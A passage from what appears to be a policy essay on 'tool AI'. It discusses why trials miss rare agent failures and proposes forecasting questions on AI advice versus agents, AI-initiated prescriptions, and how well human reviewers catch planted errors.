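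A trial is unlikely to capture rare disasters. If an agent completes 290 tasks without a serious error, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%. To be reasonably sure that the rate was below one in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 tasks without a serious error. Even then, the tasks might not include the conditions that cause a disaster, such as thousands of agents making the same mistake on the same day.

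A trial also has no opponent, so it can't show whether a small advantage would decide a contest. Researchers could put advised teams and agents in direct competition, for example at finding and fixing security holes in a simulated network. That would be informative about cyberattacks, but much less so about how governments would behave if they thought they were losing a war.

The hardest problem is predicting results for models that don't exist yet. Researchers could repeat the trial with each new model and see whether the captured share was falling, but a trend across four or five models is weak evidence about the tenth. An adviser much better at persuasion than any person might also change how people respond to advice, and a trial with today's models wouldn't detect that.

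### Questions worth forecasting

Forecasts can cover some of the events that trials can't. Foresight Institute worked with the forecasting website Metaculus to publish questions about milestones in its two scenarios, and offered $5,000 in prizes for the best comments. Forecasters can enter predictions until 2030. But reaching one of these milestones may be poor evidence about tool AI. A cure for a disease, for example, could come from AI advisers or AI agents, so a question would have to cover how people found the cure as well as whether they did.

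The Forecasting Research Institute has worked on choosing questions by how much their answers would change people's minds. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that tool AI would last. A question is worth asking her if a "yes" would raise her estimate to 80% and a "no" would lower it to 20%, but not if she would stay near 50% either way, even if the question is easy to settle.

Questions about usage are convenient because companies publish the data. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified nearly 250,000 chatbot conversations. A person led with the AI's help in 72% of them, while the AI worked with little or no human input in 18.2%, a share that reached 58.7% for making presentations. A forecaster could ask when the overall share of conversations with little or no human input will pass 50%. The answer could mislead if people moved their delegated work to dedicated agents,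 as with Anthropic's figures for its chat website.

Three sharper questions would be:

*Will advice capture at least 80% of an agent's gain on week-long tasks?* The question would cover the first randomized trial published before 2030 that compares people alone, people with an AI adviser and an AI agent alone on at least 150 shared tasks. The tasks must typically take skilled people at least 40 hours, and the adviser and the agent must use the same model. The answer is "yes" if people with the adviser achieve at least 80% of the agent's gain over people alone, on the main measure of quality that the researchers named in advance. The question is void if the agent does no better than people alone or if nobody runs such a trial.

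*Will any American state or EU country let AI start patients on new prescription drugs without a clinician approving each prescription?* The answer is "yes" if official records show that at least 1,000 patients have received such prescriptions by the end of 2029, not counting renewals or cases where a clinician has already made the diagnosis. Medicine has some of the strongest rules in favour of human decisions, so a "yes" would suggest that rules alone won't preserve tool AI for long. A "no" would be weaker evidence that they will, because the AI might not be good enough.

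*Can human reviewers catch most serious mistakes in ordinary work?* The answer is "yes" if, before 2029, a company or regulator publishes a test in which reviewers catch at least 80% of the planted errors, of which there must be at least 500. The reviewers must be doing their normal paid jobs, handle at least 50 requests a day and not know which requests contain errors. Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6%, far below the 80% threshold.
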